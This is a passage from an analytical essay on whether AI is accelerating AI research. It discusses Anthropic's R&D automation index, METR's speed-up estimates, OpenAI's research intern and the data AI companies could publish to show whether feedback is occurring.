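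But the examples date from before most researchers had used Mythos Preview, and later AI systems may be capable of much more. The model doesn't include an estimate of how many improvements are just beyond the ability of current systems. If there are many, a modest gain in ability could lead to a lot of progress quickly.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company draws on internal work records, including Slack messages, and rates work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from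 a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% in August. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3 and none had reached AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

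The index measures the share of work that Claude leads at a given time, so even a rise this steep doesn't show how much faster the company makes progress. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff would finish the same work 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true figure would be lower if supervision takes time, and higher if Claude also speeds up the work on which it only collaborates. If Claude mostly leads tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, the share can rise without staff saving any time.

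thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Even if the forecast is right, the effect on progress depends on the return to research and on how many experiments the company can run. The index would be better evidence of feedback if Anthropic published the growth of algorithmic efficiency beside it, so that outsiders could see whether efficiency grows faster as the share rises.

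### Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

A more direct test in Anthropic's safety policy is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The doubling has to last, because a single good model can make progress look several times as fast for a month or two.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The system card for Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.

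That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April conversion, under which doubling the pace would take a roughly fortyfold uplift and a 1.5-fold speed-up would take an uplift of nearly 9. Under Greenblatt's conversion, a 1.5-fold speed-up takes an uplift of only 2.7, which is close to Kwa's estimate. Redwood Research had argued that making staff about five times as fast would be enough to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's later estimate therefore suggests that its original bar was too high.

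In November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

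METR's central estimate doesn't settle whether AI has doubled the speed of progress relative to no AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone has made it between about 1.45 and 1.9 times as fast. But the earlier period already included some help from AI. For the total effect to be a doubling, AI tools would need to have sped up progress in 2024 and 2025 by 5% if AI caused the whole later increase, or by 38% if it caused only half.

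METR also found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. However, its assessment of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement.

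### OpenAI's research intern

In early September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Ramez Naam, however, read OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat.

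The two claims are compatible because a system can be good enough at research to count as an intern without improving from one model to the next. If the chart is flat, OpenAI has less reason to think that each new model speeds up research more than the last.

A flat chart would count against a pace of progress that keeps rising, but it doesn't rule out feedback altogether. Under the feedback explanation, the rate of progress depends on how much AI helps, so a high but constant level of help would produce a faster but steady pace.

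Feedback can also strengthen before it shows up in such a chart, because a new model may take half a year or more to affect its successors. But a model that researchers began using in March 2026 should have affected its successors by the end of that year, or by spring 2027 if development is slow. If performance on the same tasks is still flat after that, the delay is no longer a good explanation.

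### Data that would separate the two readings

Cunningham and colleagues published a wish list of data that they think AI companies could share. They give priority to three gaps:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside each company
- how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents
- how much models contribute to research directly, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

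They also ask for the training compute of new models, results from AI systems working on real training problems, and separate staff numbers for researchers and engineers. They propose measuring h with a randomised trial of how much productivity rises with extra capability. A company could give some teams a new model and others its predecessor for a few months, then compare their research results. This would measure h far better than asking people to imagine working without AI.

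The most useful evidence for choosing between the two readings would be a quarterly estimate of algorithmic efficiency, measured as how much compute the company needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If that amount fell to a third of its previous level each year both before and after staff got Mythos Preview, while training compute rose sharply in a single step, that would support an outside jump. If it began to fall to a sixth each year once staff had the model, feedback would be the better explanation, provided that the company hadn't also sharply increased its staff or its compute for experiments. The spending data are needed to check for such increases.

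The share of advances that AI produces would be less decisive evidence, because in the apple-picking model agents could make most of the discoveries after each release without changing the long-run rate.

Anthropic already has much of this information. METR's investigators saw historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, along with surveys and records of which staff had contributed to progress. McCandlish said Anthropic had redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but publishing one efficiency figure a quarter would reveal much less about them. Competitors would still learn how fast Anthropic is moving, so the company may not publish the figure voluntarily. CSET notes that public evidence on automated AI research depends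 almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and argues that well-designed transparency measures could improve access.
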